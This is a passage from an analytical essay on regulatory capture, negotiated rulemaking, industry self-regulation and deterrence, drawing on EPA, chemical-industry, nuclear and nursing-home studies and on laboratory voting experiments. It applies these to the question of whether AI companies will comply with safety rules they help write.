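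To test whether rules got weaker, Wagner and colleagues had coders read the EPA's own account of the main comments on each proposal and record whether the agency had strengthened or weakened the rule in response. The more comments industry sent, the more weakening changes the agency made. However, the coders counted every change equally, so dropping a form counted as much as raising an emissions limit. Wagner and colleagues also suggest that the EPA may expect pressure and therefore propose a stricter rule than it otherwise would, in which case some of the weakening would be ordinary bargaining.

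Business doesn't always dominate rulemaking. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* reports research by Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies respond especially to coalitions that represent different kinds of organisations. In later work on 36 transport rules, Susan Yackee found that business took part heavily and influenced some of the rules, but didn't dominate. She thought comments from state and local officials might have helped to prevent business from dominating.

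These studies compare texts, so they can show that a rule moved towards what business wanted, but not whether companies then followed it.

### Negotiated rulemaking

In negotiated rulemaking, companies do more than send comments and hope the agency agrees. They sit on a committee with the agency and other affected groups, and the committee tries to agree on a draft rule. Negotiated rulemaking is the main real-world test of whether helping to write a rule makes companies accept it.

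The law professor Peter Schuck proposed the idea in 1979, and Philip Harter turned it into a practical procedure in 1982. Harter argued that a rule supported by the affected interests would have a political legitimacy that other rules arguably lack. The Federal Aviation Administration tried the procedure in 1983, for a rule on airline staff's flying hours, and Congress formally authorised it in 1990.

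Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, explain how negotiated rulemaking works under the 1990 act. The agency first decides whether negotiation would serve the public interest, considering, among other things, whether the rule affects a limited number of identifiable interests and whether they are likely to agree in a reasonable time. It then publishes a list of those interests and the people it proposes to represent them, and anyone who feels left out can apply to join. The committee normally has at most 25 members, including at least one from the agency, and aims for unanimous agreement. If it succeeds, the agency bases its proposed rule on the agreed text, and the proposal goes through notice and comment like any other. The agency isn't bound by the agreement and remains responsible for the final rule.

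Supporters hoped negotiating rules would make them quicker to write and less likely to end up in court. Coglianese tested both hopes by comparing all 12 rules the EPA had negotiated with the significant rules it had made in the usual way.

| | Negotiated EPA rules | Significant EPA rules made in the usual way |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to develop | 2.8 years | 3.0 years |
| Share challenged in court | 50% (6 of 12) | 35% |

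Negotiation saved almost no time and didn't prevent lawsuits. Twelve rules are too few to show that it causes them. If negotiated rules faced the same 35% risk as the others, six or more of the 12 would still be challenged about one time in five. But negotiated rules should have done better than average because, as Coglianese points out, agencies tend to pick the easier rules for negotiation.

Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein asked people who had taken part in EPA rulemakings, some negotiated and some conventional, what they thought of the process and the result. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) reports that business, environmental and government participants all rated negotiation more highly. They said that they had learned more and that the rules were better. But 95% of those who had negotiated named something they disliked, and according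 to Coglianese, participants in negotiated rulemakings were more than three times as likely as those in conventional ones to complain that the process took too long.

Freeman and Langbein call the main result a "legitimacy benefit" and consider it more important than saving time or avoiding lawsuits. Participants were more satisfied mostly because they thought the rule was better than the one they would otherwise have got. But they were still more satisfied after the analysis accounted for how much they thought the rule benefited their own organisation. This fits the laboratory finding that people value having a say for reasons other than what they get out of it.

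People who spent months negotiating a rule may have talked themselves into liking it. Freeman and Langbein reply that participants in conventional rulemaking also put in effort, and that it doesn't matter why people accept a rule. But the reason does matter if satisfaction is supposed to make companies comply years later, because satisfaction that comes from having just finished a hard job might not last.

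Freeman and Langbein also considered whether the extra satisfaction was a sign of capture, and concluded that it probably wasn't. Participants thought the EPA and big business had the most influence under both procedures, and the agency seemed equally responsive under both. Environmental groups were slightly more likely to seem unusually influential in negotiations. Freeman and Langbein conclude that negotiation at worst allows partial capture, and no more than conventional rulemaking does. This is reassuring only if conventional rulemaking was fairly balanced, and the EPA's contact logs suggest it wasn't.

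Freeman and Langbein define "legitimacy" as the acceptability of a rule to the people who helped develop it, so a rule could score very well even if it suited every company on the committee at the expense of people living near the factories. They rightly answer that satisfied participants don't necessarily mean a worse rule for everyone else, but Kerwin and Langbein didn't measure how good the rules were. Coglianese objects that they compared only perceptions, and that they compared the views of people who had negotiated with those of people who had only sent in comments.

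None of these studies measured compliance. Coglianese measured how long rules took to make and counted the lawsuits against them, while Kerwin and Langbein collected opinions. Freeman and Langbein mention higher compliance only as something early supporters hoped for. Lawsuits are a poor substitute for measuring compliance, because a company can obey a rule it challenged in court or ignore one it praised.

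### What 121 managers thought of other firms' changes

Malesky and Taussig used the Vietnamese chemicals rule to test whether other firms see changes that come from industry as weakening a rule. The drafters had changed eight clauses because of comments from firms in and around Hanoi, and six others because of comments from official experts. In 2015, the researchers showed 121 managers in Ho Chi Minh City the old and new versions of all 14 clauses, without saying which version was new or which clauses firms had influenced. They randomly assigned some managers to choose the version that was better for business, and the rest to choose the one that protected employees more.

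The researchers reasoned that if firms had mainly been cutting their costs, their changes should appeal most to managers who were thinking about business. If firms had improved the rule, their changes should appeal most to managers who were thinking about safety. These are the estimated chances that a manager preferred the new version, after adjusting for whether independent specialists thought the change made workers safer:

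| Managers asked about | Changes prompted by experts | Changes prompted by firms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business performance | 42% | 59% | 17 points |
| Worker safety | 36% | 60% | 24 points |

Malesky and Taussig take the larger gap in the second row as evidence that firms' comments made better law, but this evidence is weak. Managers liked the firms' changes about equally under both questions, so the gap was larger mainly because those asked about safety were less keen on the experts' changes. The difference between the two gaps was significant only at the 10% level. The size of the gaps also depends heavily on the adjustment. In the raw figures, the gap among managers asked about business was less than four points.

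The independent specialists judged that three of the eight changes prompted by firms made workers less safe, two made them safer and three made no difference. One of the harmful changes cut the minimum distance between welding and a chemical store from 20 metres to 15. They judged that one of the six changes prompted by experts made workers less safe, two made them safer and three made no difference. With so few changes, the difference between firms and experts could easily be due to chance. But firms' comments clearly improved some parts of this law and weakened others.

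When a rule change prompted by firms made workers safer, 93% of managers chose the new version, compared with 29% when it made workers less safe. This suggests that managers don't automatically want weaker rules, though choosing the safer version in a survey has no consequences for them.

Malesky and Taussig also told some managers that the revisions followed advice from safety experts, and others that the revisions followed comments from over 400 small and medium-sized firms. This didn't affect which clauses managers preferred, but those who heard about the firms were about 19 percentage points less likely to agree that officials use regulations to extract informal payments. Only 72 of the 121 managers gave a usable answer to that question, and the researchers estimated the rest, but the result was similar without the estimates. So consulting some firms may improve other firms' opinion of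 the regulator. The researchers didn't measure whether it also makes those other firms comply.

### How AI companies influence policy

For AI, the most direct evidence on capture comes from interviews. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues asked 17 experts on US AI policy how the industry tries to influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers pay attention to, and thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven mentioned the companies' high status, and seven mentioned influence through the media. The experts worried most that the companies' influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others.

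The list resembles what researchers found at US agencies, where early access and technical knowledge also mattered. Experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of 17 interviews, which shows that they have noticed it but doesn't measure how much it has changed any law. The interviewers also asked specifically about capture, so the experts had little reason to say much about cases where a company's advice had improved a rule.

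One case is better documented. In 2022, OpenAI sent a paper to European officials who were working on the EU's AI Act, and TIME published it in June 2023. In it, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", a category that carries heavy legal duties. The text that the European Parliament approved in 2023 didn't automatically put such systems in that category. More recently, campaigners have complained that AI companies had better access than other groups to the drafting of the EU's code of practice.

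### What it would take to prove capture

The OpenAI case looks like capture to people who already expect it, because the company asked for something that would save it money and lawmakers adopted a text close to what it wanted. But other companies had asked for much the same thing, and there were respectable arguments for regulating risky uses of a system instead of the system itself.

Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars and journalists often allege capture on this sort of evidence. In *Preventing Capture* (2014), they set a higher standard, in line with their strict definition. The change must have harmed the public, and the industry must have meant to bring it about.

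Few of the studies above meet that standard. Yackee and Yackee show that rules moved towards what business wanted, but not that this harmed the public. The Vietnamese study comes closer, because independent specialists judged whether each change made workers less safe, and the researchers knew which changes had followed firms' comments. But the drafters may have had good reasons for some concessions. The specialists judged only safety, and a 15-metre gap might be sensible for a small workshop that has no room for 20 metres.

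A high standard of proof also has a drawback, since much of the evidence of capture is in private conversations. If early, unrecorded lobbying is the most effective kind, the cases that are easiest to prove may not be the worst ones. A sensible regulator would take precautions against capture without waiting for proof.

### Giving the public a seat

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed such a precaution in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They thought regulators get less compliance when they treat every company as a suspect, so they wanted to keep the benefits of cooperation. But the closer a regulator and a company become, the easier it is for them to make deals at the public's expense. Their solution, tripartism, was to add a public interest group as a third party. The group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and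 have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

This proposal addresses several of the mechanisms of capture. A group with full information can challenge a company's claim that a test would take six months. If the group is involved from the start, it can question the basic approach before that approach is settled. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that companies might capture the group too, so they wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its place.

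The American evidence suggests that being allowed to take part isn't enough without money. Public interest groups could contact the EPA about its air pollution rules, but they averaged less than one early contact per rule. In Kerwin and Langbein's interviews, smaller and poorer groups found it harder to decide whether to join a negotiation, and bore a disproportionate share of the costs. Wei and colleagues recommend better access for civil society in AI policy, along with independent funding. The funding matters because a group that depends on AI companies for grants or computing power is a poor check on them.

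Full information would also be harder to share in AI than in most industries. Results from testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons could be dangerous if they leaked, so a group would need secure facilities and vetted staff before it could see them. Only a few well-funded organisations could then take on the role, and rivals would find it harder to replace one that had grown too close to the companies.

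A group with the right to sue could take a company to court for breaking the final rule, even if the group had lost every argument about the wording. The company would have to take that risk into account whether or not it had helped write the rule.

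## The view that outside pressure, not authorship, makes rules hold

Many economists think most compliance comes from outside threats, such as lawsuits. On their view, a company follows a safety rule when breaking it would cost more than following it, so a company that wrote its own rule will keep it only as long as somebody outside is checking.

### When breaking a rule pays

The argument fits in one line. Let p be the chance that somebody catches and penalises the company for breaking the rule, F what the penalty costs the company, and C the cost of complying. A company that cares only about money complies when

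p × F > C

Suppose a safety test would delay a new AI model by two weeks and cost the company $4 million in lost sales. A regulator would fine the company $20 million for skipping the test, but has only a 5% chance of finding out. The expected penalty is $1 million (0.05 × $20 million), so the company skips the test. If the regulator starts checking test records and the chance of detection rises to 25%, the expected penalty becomes $5 million and the company runs the test. In theory, raising the fine to $100 million and leaving the chance at 5% would have the same effect.

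F includes fines, any loss of customers and any rise in insurance premiums. The last two can matter more than the law does. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation couldn't by itself make this company run the test, even if skipping it were certain to be detected.

The formula doesn't include who wrote the rule, but a company that helps write it can change all three numbers. It can lower C by making the rule easier to follow, and lower p by making the wording vaguer. It may also raise F, because breaking its own promise is more embarrassing than breaking somebody else's rule. People who hold the outside-pressure view can accept all of this, but they doubt that writing a rule creates a sense of duty strong enough to matter when the expected penalty is small.

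### A chemical industry code with no penalties

Industries sometimes write their own safety codes with no real penalty for breaking them. If writing rules were enough to make companies follow them, these codes should work even without penalties.

The best-studied industry-written code is Responsible Care, which the main trade association of the US chemical industry launched in 1989. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), explain why the industry wanted it. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careless company hurt the reputation of careful ones. The industry therefore wrote the code in response to outside pressure.

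Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. The part on pollution required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could meet it by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent in the results, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the code.

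King and Lenox thought the code might still work, because leading companies could embarrass laggards at meetings, managers could absorb new values, and members could teach each other how to pollute less. But a company could also join for the good name and then do very little. After an accident, it could even cite its membership as evidence that it hadn't been negligent. In that case the code would lower F for its members, and they might take less care than before.

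King and Lenox used data on the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the EPA. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies took part in the code in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method, which relies on companies that joined or left during the period. Few companies did either, so this method had little data to work with. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members did. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies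 that hadn't joined.

There is an obvious selection effect here, because companies that polluted more than others in their branch were more likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove it with data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They looked for facts that affect whether a company joins but not how much a particular plant pollutes. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might persuade the whole company to join, but it wouldn't directly change what the company's plant in Louisiana emits. (This breaks down if cleaner technology spreads from one plant to the other.)

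They estimated that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants whose owners hadn't joined. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated effect of membership equalled nearly four years of that decline. Relying on the exact figure would be misleading, though, because the earlier version found an increase of 7–9% in air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some of its analyses. Neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average.

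The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found something quite different when they looked at accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that joining Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. According to their slides on the same research, these accidents killed at least one person or put three in hospital. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, gave a fall of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which is less than a quarter of the first estimate but also a reduction.

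This is the best evidence in the chemical industry against the outside-pressure view, because the code carried no greater penalty for bad safety practice than for pollution. A defender of the view could answer that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, leads to lawsuits and makes the news, so p is close to 1 even without an inspector. A slow release of toxic chemicals mostly harms other people, who may never trace it to the plant. But non-members fear accidents too, so that fear doesn't explain why members had fewer. The code may have taught companies how to prevent accidents they already wanted to avoid.

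### What happened when auditors arrived

The association later tightened the programme. A defender quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) pointed to a "modernized management system" in place of the old codes, and from 2005 every member needed a certificate from an independent auditor. If the problem had been a lack of checks, members should have improved after these changes.

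Third-party certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants followed from 1996 to 2010, according to *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019). *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

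These results suggest that checking does little on its own. An auditor can only check a company against the code, so if the code requires a plan for reducing waste, a company can pass just by having one. In the formula, certification raises p, but p × F stays small if the penalty for failing is small, and C stays small if the code requires little. So Responsible Care may have failed to cut pollution because it had no penalties, because it had no targets, or both. The emissions data can't distinguish between these explanations because they measure pollution, not whether companies followed the code.

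### Nuclear plants and the "gorilla in the closet"

Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry that policed itself well. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a transformation in safety afterwards. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews.

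INPO differed from Responsible Care in at least three ways, each of which changes a different part of the calculation. The first was the quality of its inspections. INPO is an industry body that periodically evaluates plants, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says that INPO's inspectors were experienced plant operators who knew where to look. Such inspectors raise p, because paperwork won't fool someone who has run a control room.

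Insurance added to the pressure on nuclear companies to follow the rules. Under American law, the companies in effect insured each other, so an accident at one plant would cost all of them money. Devanney adds that a plant outside the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, and a plant can't run without it. This comes from a single partisan source, but if it is right, INPO membership was formally voluntary but required in practice.

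The threat of NRC action backed both. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which could then inspect for itself, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They borrow Rees's phrase for this, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Two disclosures could be enough because companies that believe a threat don't need to see it used often.

Nobody can say how much each of these contributed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly all companies tend to join such programmes at once, which leaves almost no outsiders to compare them with. Rees's careful history can't show what would have happened without INPO. King and Lenox also mention that the nuclear industry had few companies and that regulation limited competition between them. The most advanced AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely, and if one had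 an accident, the others wouldn't automatically have to pay.

King later concluded more broadly, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes use outside coercion and impartial evaluation and give members a forum for negotiating new rules. On this account, participation keeps the rules workable, while outsiders make sure that members follow them.

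### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies that promise to police themselves do so, using American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. As this view predicts, sites were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. The evidence is stronger than it may look, because if regulators watched the worst sites most closely, that would tend to make surveillance look less effective than it was.

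Short and Toffel's other main result was that sites were more likely to keep their promise if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. This fits the formula less well, because if compliance depended only on p × F, a threat could never make it worse. Short and Toffel think heavy-handed threats can undermine a company's own motivation to behave well. A selection effect could also explain the result, since a company that volunteers before anyone threatens it probably meant to comply anyway.

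Sites with a poor record were significantly less likely to follow through on self-policing. It therefore works worst for the companies that most need policing, and Short and Toffel conclude that it can't replace ordinary enforcement.

### What 410 chief executives expected

The most direct test of the formula found little support for it. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed the chief executives of 410 Australian nursing homes, whose inspection regime they later used to study fairness. They chose nursing homes because the theory should work there. The homes had about 40 employees on average and hardly any middle management, so a chief executive who feared a penalty could tell the staff to fix the problem.

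The interviewers asked each executive how likely the government was to find out if the home kept failing six standards, how likely it then was to impose each of several penalties, and how much each penalty would hurt. The penalties ranged from a $2,000 fine to the loss of the home's licence. Braithwaite and Makkai multiplied the answers together for each penalty and added up the results to estimate p × F as each executive saw it. They then compared these estimates with the inspectors' ratings.

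The correlation was −0.01. Neither the likelihood of penalties nor their severity predicted compliance. The only partial support was that executives who thought their state government was likely to catch them ran slightly more compliant homes, with a correlation of 0.10. Even this is odd, because the federal government had taken over most inspections, and the perceived chance of federal detection made no difference.

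Braithwaite and Makkai looked for conditions under which the theory might hold. They separately analyzed executives who owned the homes they ran, homes run for profit, and executives who said they had thought about the legal consequences. They also allowed for how emotional the executives were and how strongly they believed in the standards. None of these analyses supported the theory. When they split the standards by how much they cost to meet, they ran 174 further tests, excluding state detection, and found five significant effects, fewer than the nine or so expected by chance.

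This study's limitations are reasons not to give up on deterrence because of its results. Some executives told interviewers that their answers were wild guesses, and noisy answers make real relationships harder to see. The estimates of C were even rougher. The measure of penalties also left out damage to a home's reputation, which Braithwaite and Makkai say later research should include.

More importantly, every home in the study had just had a thorough inspection. On average, the executives put the chance of federal detection at 76%, and Braithwaite and Makkai considered their estimates of both detection and penalties unrealistically high. The study compares executives who were more and less worried under the same regime, so it can't show what they would have done if inspections had stopped, as they would for a company whose safety policy nobody checks.

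Executives' belief in the standards predicted inspectors' ratings slightly better than fear did. Inspectors gave somewhat higher ratings to homes whose executives thought the standards desirable and practical. This supports having rules that make sense to the people who have to follow them, whoever wrote them.

### Persuasion first, penalties later

Under responsive regulation, regulators try to use both duty and fear. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, whose proposal for public interest groups belongs to the same theory, picture enforcement as a pyramid. At the bottom, an inspector explains the problem and asks the company to fix it. If the company does nothing, the regulator sends a formal warning, then seeks a fine, then prosecutes, and finally takes away the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator returns to milder measures.

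The order matters because the regulator doesn't know in advance which companies will cooperate. Starting with a fine would waste money on companies that would have fixed the problem anyway, and might make them resentful. But if the regulator never went beyond persuasion, the other companies could do as they please. In the formula, F is small for a first breach and rises each time the company refuses to cooperate. Most cases should end with persuasion or a mild penalty, provided that companies believe the regulator will impose the harshest one if they keep refusing.

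That belief can be hard to sustain. Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007), in *Regulating Aged Care*, describe an American nursing home so bad that inspectors thought it should probably close. The inspectors took only weak action because they had recently had a rough time with another home's lawyer and didn't want to repeat it. They had also required staff at the home to write their own goals for residents' care plans, and the staff came up with "Smoke in room only 3 days a week". Braithwaite and colleagues call this ritualism, which means following a rule's procedures while losing sight of its purpose.

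Some researchers suggest that a regulator should bring in other organisations as it escalates its response, because a single line of control tends to fail. One example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' reports to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Responsive regulation also assumes that the regulator has time to escalate. If a nursing home ignores a warning in March, the regulator can fine it in June. Residents may suffer in between, but the regulator gets another chance to make the home comply. If a company is about to release an AI model that could do irreversible harm, the regulator may need to start with severe sanctions.

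### Telling duty from fear

People who believe in legitimacy would add a term to the formula. If D is what a company would give up to keep a rule it feels bound by, it complies when

p × F + D > C

In the earlier example, the test cost $4 million and the expected penalty was $1 million. A company that would give up $3.5 million to keep its word would run the test, although the penalty alone would not be enough reason to. The dispute is about whether D is large enough to matter in a competitive company, and whether having a say in the rule increases it.

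To separate the two views, an experiment that lets companies comment by lot on a fixed text would also have to vary whether anyone inspects. With invented compliance rates, the two views predict this:

| Companies | With strict inspections, on either view | Without inspections, if only pressure matters | Without inspections, if a say creates duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a say | 90% | 40% | 70% |
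| Had no say | 90% | 40% | 40% |

Strict inspections hide any difference authorship makes, because everyone complies anyway. This makes the effect hard to measure in well-inspected industries, and it will also be hard to measure for codes that governments back with fines, as the EU's AI Act does for general-purpose models. Laboratory experiments in which some groups vote for a penalty and others have the same penalty imposed on them come closer to isolating the effect, because enforcement is the same for both.

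If companies that had a say in the rules followed them more closely than others did, even without inspections, concern for reputation could still explain the difference. Those companies might expect journalists or customers to judge them harshly for breaking a rule they had publicly helped to write. Researchers would need to look at conduct that companies expect to stay private, such as whether engineers run the full test or a shortened one when the company will share only the final pass or fail.

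## Does choosing a rule change behaviour? Votes, goals and medical standards

Economists use the term "democracy premium" for any extra effect a rule has because people chose it themselves. They have mostly looked for this effect in laboratory games, where they can keep the rule and its penalties fixed and vary who chose it.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

In research outside the laboratory, cited by Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) in *Institutions and Behavior*, Pranab Bardhan found that farmers were less likely to break irrigation rules they had written themselves. But farmers who can agree on rules probably get on better with each other than farmers who can't, and might have followed imposed rules just as well.

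A made-up example shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose careful people follow a rule 90% of the time and careless people follow it 30% of the time, whoever chose it. A group of three careful people and one careless person will probably vote for the rule, and will then follow it 75% of the time on average. If a lottery imposes the same rule on other groups of four, which average two careful members, they will follow it 60% of the time. The gap is 15 percentage points, even though voting changed nobody's behaviour.

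Assigning people to groups at random doesn't solve this problem, because the groups that vote to adopt the rule are the ones that happened to get more careful members.

### A vote that the computer could override

Dal Bó and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with 276 undergraduates at Brown University, whom they divided at random into groups of four. For ten rounds, a computer paired each student with another member of their group to play a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

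The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a partner who cooperated. The table shows how many points a student earned in each case, with 50 points worth a dollar.

| The student's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect, without the fine | 60 | 40 |
| Defect, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

With the fine, cooperating earns two points more than defecting if the partner cooperates, but much less if the partner defects. A student who cares only about money should therefore cooperate only if the partner is more than about 94% likely to do so. Because the fine makes cooperation reasonable without forcing it, the way the group got the fine could still affect what students do.

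By the tenth round, only 7% of students were cooperating. In the vote, 53% supported the fine. The computer then decided at random whether to count each group's votes. If it counted them, the majority won, and the computer broke any tie. Otherwise, it decided at random whether the group got the fine. The students learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied, but not how many people had voted for it. Then they played ten more rounds.

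Thanks to the override, some students who voted the same way faced the same fine for different reasons. Some had it because their group chose it, and others because the computer did. These are the shares who cooperated in the first round after the vote, in groups that had the fine:

| Students | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Voted against the fine | 41% | 42% |
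| All | 72% | 50% |

The comparison in the bottom row is misleading because supporters of the fine, who cooperated more anyway, made up 76% of students in the groups that chose it but only 52% in the groups that had it imposed. The other rows compare students who voted the same way. The gap between the two kinds of group was still 24 points among supporters, which would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments, but there was no gap among opponents.

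So in that round, the premium came entirely from people who had got what they voted for. Among supporters, it lasted through the remaining rounds, at 20 to 32 points. Opponents also cooperated more for a few rounds if their group had chosen the fine, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated.

When a group votes for the fine, its members also learn that at least two of the four wanted it, and they may cooperate because they expect others to. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran more sessions in which they told students whether at least two or at most two members had supported the fine. Among supporters who had the fine imposed but knew that at least two members wanted it, 62.5% cooperated. That is still well below 82%, which suggests that information explains only about a fifth of the premium.

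The premium also varied with mathematical ability. It was 49 points among supporters with lower maths scores on a university admissions test and close to zero among those with higher scores. Dal Bó and colleagues take this as more evidence against the information explanation, because stronger students should be better at working out what a vote reveals. Engineers might therefore not show the same premium, although these subgroups are too small to prove much.

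### Splitting the effect into three parts

The override also makes it possible to divide up the difference between groups that voted for the fine and groups that voted against it:

total effect = selection effect + effect of the imposed rule + democracy premium

In the Brown experiment, 72.2% of students cooperated in groups that voted the fine in, and 17.5% in groups that voted it down. The total effect was therefore 54.7 percentage points.

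Part of this is selection, because only 31% of students in the groups that rejected the fine had supported it. If those groups had contained 76% supporters, like the groups that adopted it, their cooperation rate would have been 21.8% instead of 17.5%, so selection accounts for 4.3 percentage points.

The effect of the imposed rule comes from the groups whose votes the computer ignored. Dal Bó and colleagues compared those that got the fine with those that didn't, again adjusting for the share of supporters, and reported an effect of 36 points. The remaining 14 points are the democracy premium. The fine's effect was therefore about 40% larger when the group chose it by vote. (The cooperation rates they published actually give 35 and 15 points, which would make it about 44% larger.)

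A researcher at Hamburg University later applied the same method to elected representatives, in an experiment that the journal Experimental Economics published in 2022. In the treatment called indirect democracy, 140 participants in groups of four each elected one member, whose preference decided whether the group got the fine. Half the time, the computer ignored the representative and chose at random. In percentage points, the result was:

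60.42 = 1.05 + 12.16 + 47.21

The premium is a difference between two differences, so it grows if people cooperate more after choosing the fine or if they cooperate less after rejecting it. This result therefore may not mean that choosing the fine mattered almost four times as much as the fine itself.

In Hamburg, cooperation was about 17 points higher when the representative chose the fine than when the computer imposed it. When the representative turned the fine down, only about a quarter of participants cooperated, less than half the rate in groups that the computer left without a fine. A large part of the 47 points therefore seems to come from the groups that rejected the fine, of which there were only six. The 17 points are more relevant than the 47 to somebody deciding whether to impose a safety rule or let people choose it.

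In another treatment, a lottery picked the member who decided for the group. The premium was then 19 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that it matters how people get the power to decide for others. The staff who write an AI company's safety policy are more like the member picked by lottery than the elected one, because the engineers who have to follow the policy didn't choose them.

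The two experiments also differ on who responds to a vote. At Brown, the premium came at first from people who had wanted the fine, while in Hamburg it came largely from people who hadn't. This matters for safety rules because a regulator most needs to win over those who opposed the rule.

### What the other experiments found

Markussen and Tyran (2023), in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, reviewed experiments on whether people cooperate more under rules they chose. They name about two dozen papers that found a positive effect, and 16 that found mixed results, no effect or a negative one. They conclude that the positive effect isn't a "stylized fact", economists' term for a pattern regular enough to take for granted. Their encyclopedia version, *A dividend of democracy* (2025), gives the same mixed picture. Counting papers probably makes the positive effect look more common than it is,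 because journals tend to prefer positive results.

They discuss three ways a vote could lead to more cooperation: selection, signalling and motivation. In signalling, people who vote for a rule show others that they intend to follow it. Motivation covers the sense of legitimacy that Tyler describes.

Signalling seems to work best in small groups. Thomas Jensen and Markussen found that voting had a much stronger effect in groups of two or four than in groups of ten. Kent Messer and colleagues found that voting increased contributions to a shared fund only when people could also talk and make non-binding promises. Few companies build the most advanced AI models, and they talk to each other, so signalling might work among them. But competitors learn little from a company's promise to follow a rule if following it requires little sacrifice.

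The effect of voting on motivation seems to depend partly on culture. In Switzerland, Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld found that a mild fine for not contributing to a shared fund worked much better when people had voted for it. When Björn Vollan and colleagues repeated the experiment in China, people cooperated more under imposed rules. But experimenters have found benefits from electing leaders in Uganda and Egypt, so the difference isn't simply between Western countries and the rest. Markussen and Tyran say researchers still don't know which parts of a culture matter.

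Several of the negative results involve people who lost the vote. A majority may feel more committed to the rule it chose, while the minority feels pushed around and cooperates less. The average effect can then be zero even if the vote changed nearly everyone's behaviour.

### Voting with and without enforcement

DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015), in *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, studied what happens to people who lose a vote. They put 160 students at Indiana University into 40 groups of four. Each group's members collected tokens, worth two cents each, from a shared on-screen field. Tokens grew back faster where more of them remained, so a group could earn more in total by holding back, but a member who did so risked losing the tokens to somebody greedier.

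After three rounds without a rule, half the groups voted on one. The options included waiting 60 seconds before collecting anything and keeping to one's own quarter of the field. The researchers imposed rules on the other groups, making each rule as common among them as among the groups that voted. In half the groups of each kind, members could also punish somebody by giving up one token to take two from that person. After three rounds under these conditions, the groups played the last three without punishments.

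| | Members could punish each other | Members could not |
|---|---|---|
| Group voted on the rule | Largest harvest, which held up after punishment ended | About the same as with an imposed rule |
| Researchers imposed the rule | Smallest harvest, and the field emptied faster after punishment ended | About the same as with a vote |

In the last three rounds, groups that had faced both an imposed rule and punishment emptied the field after about 125 seconds of a four-minute round. The other groups took about 210 seconds.

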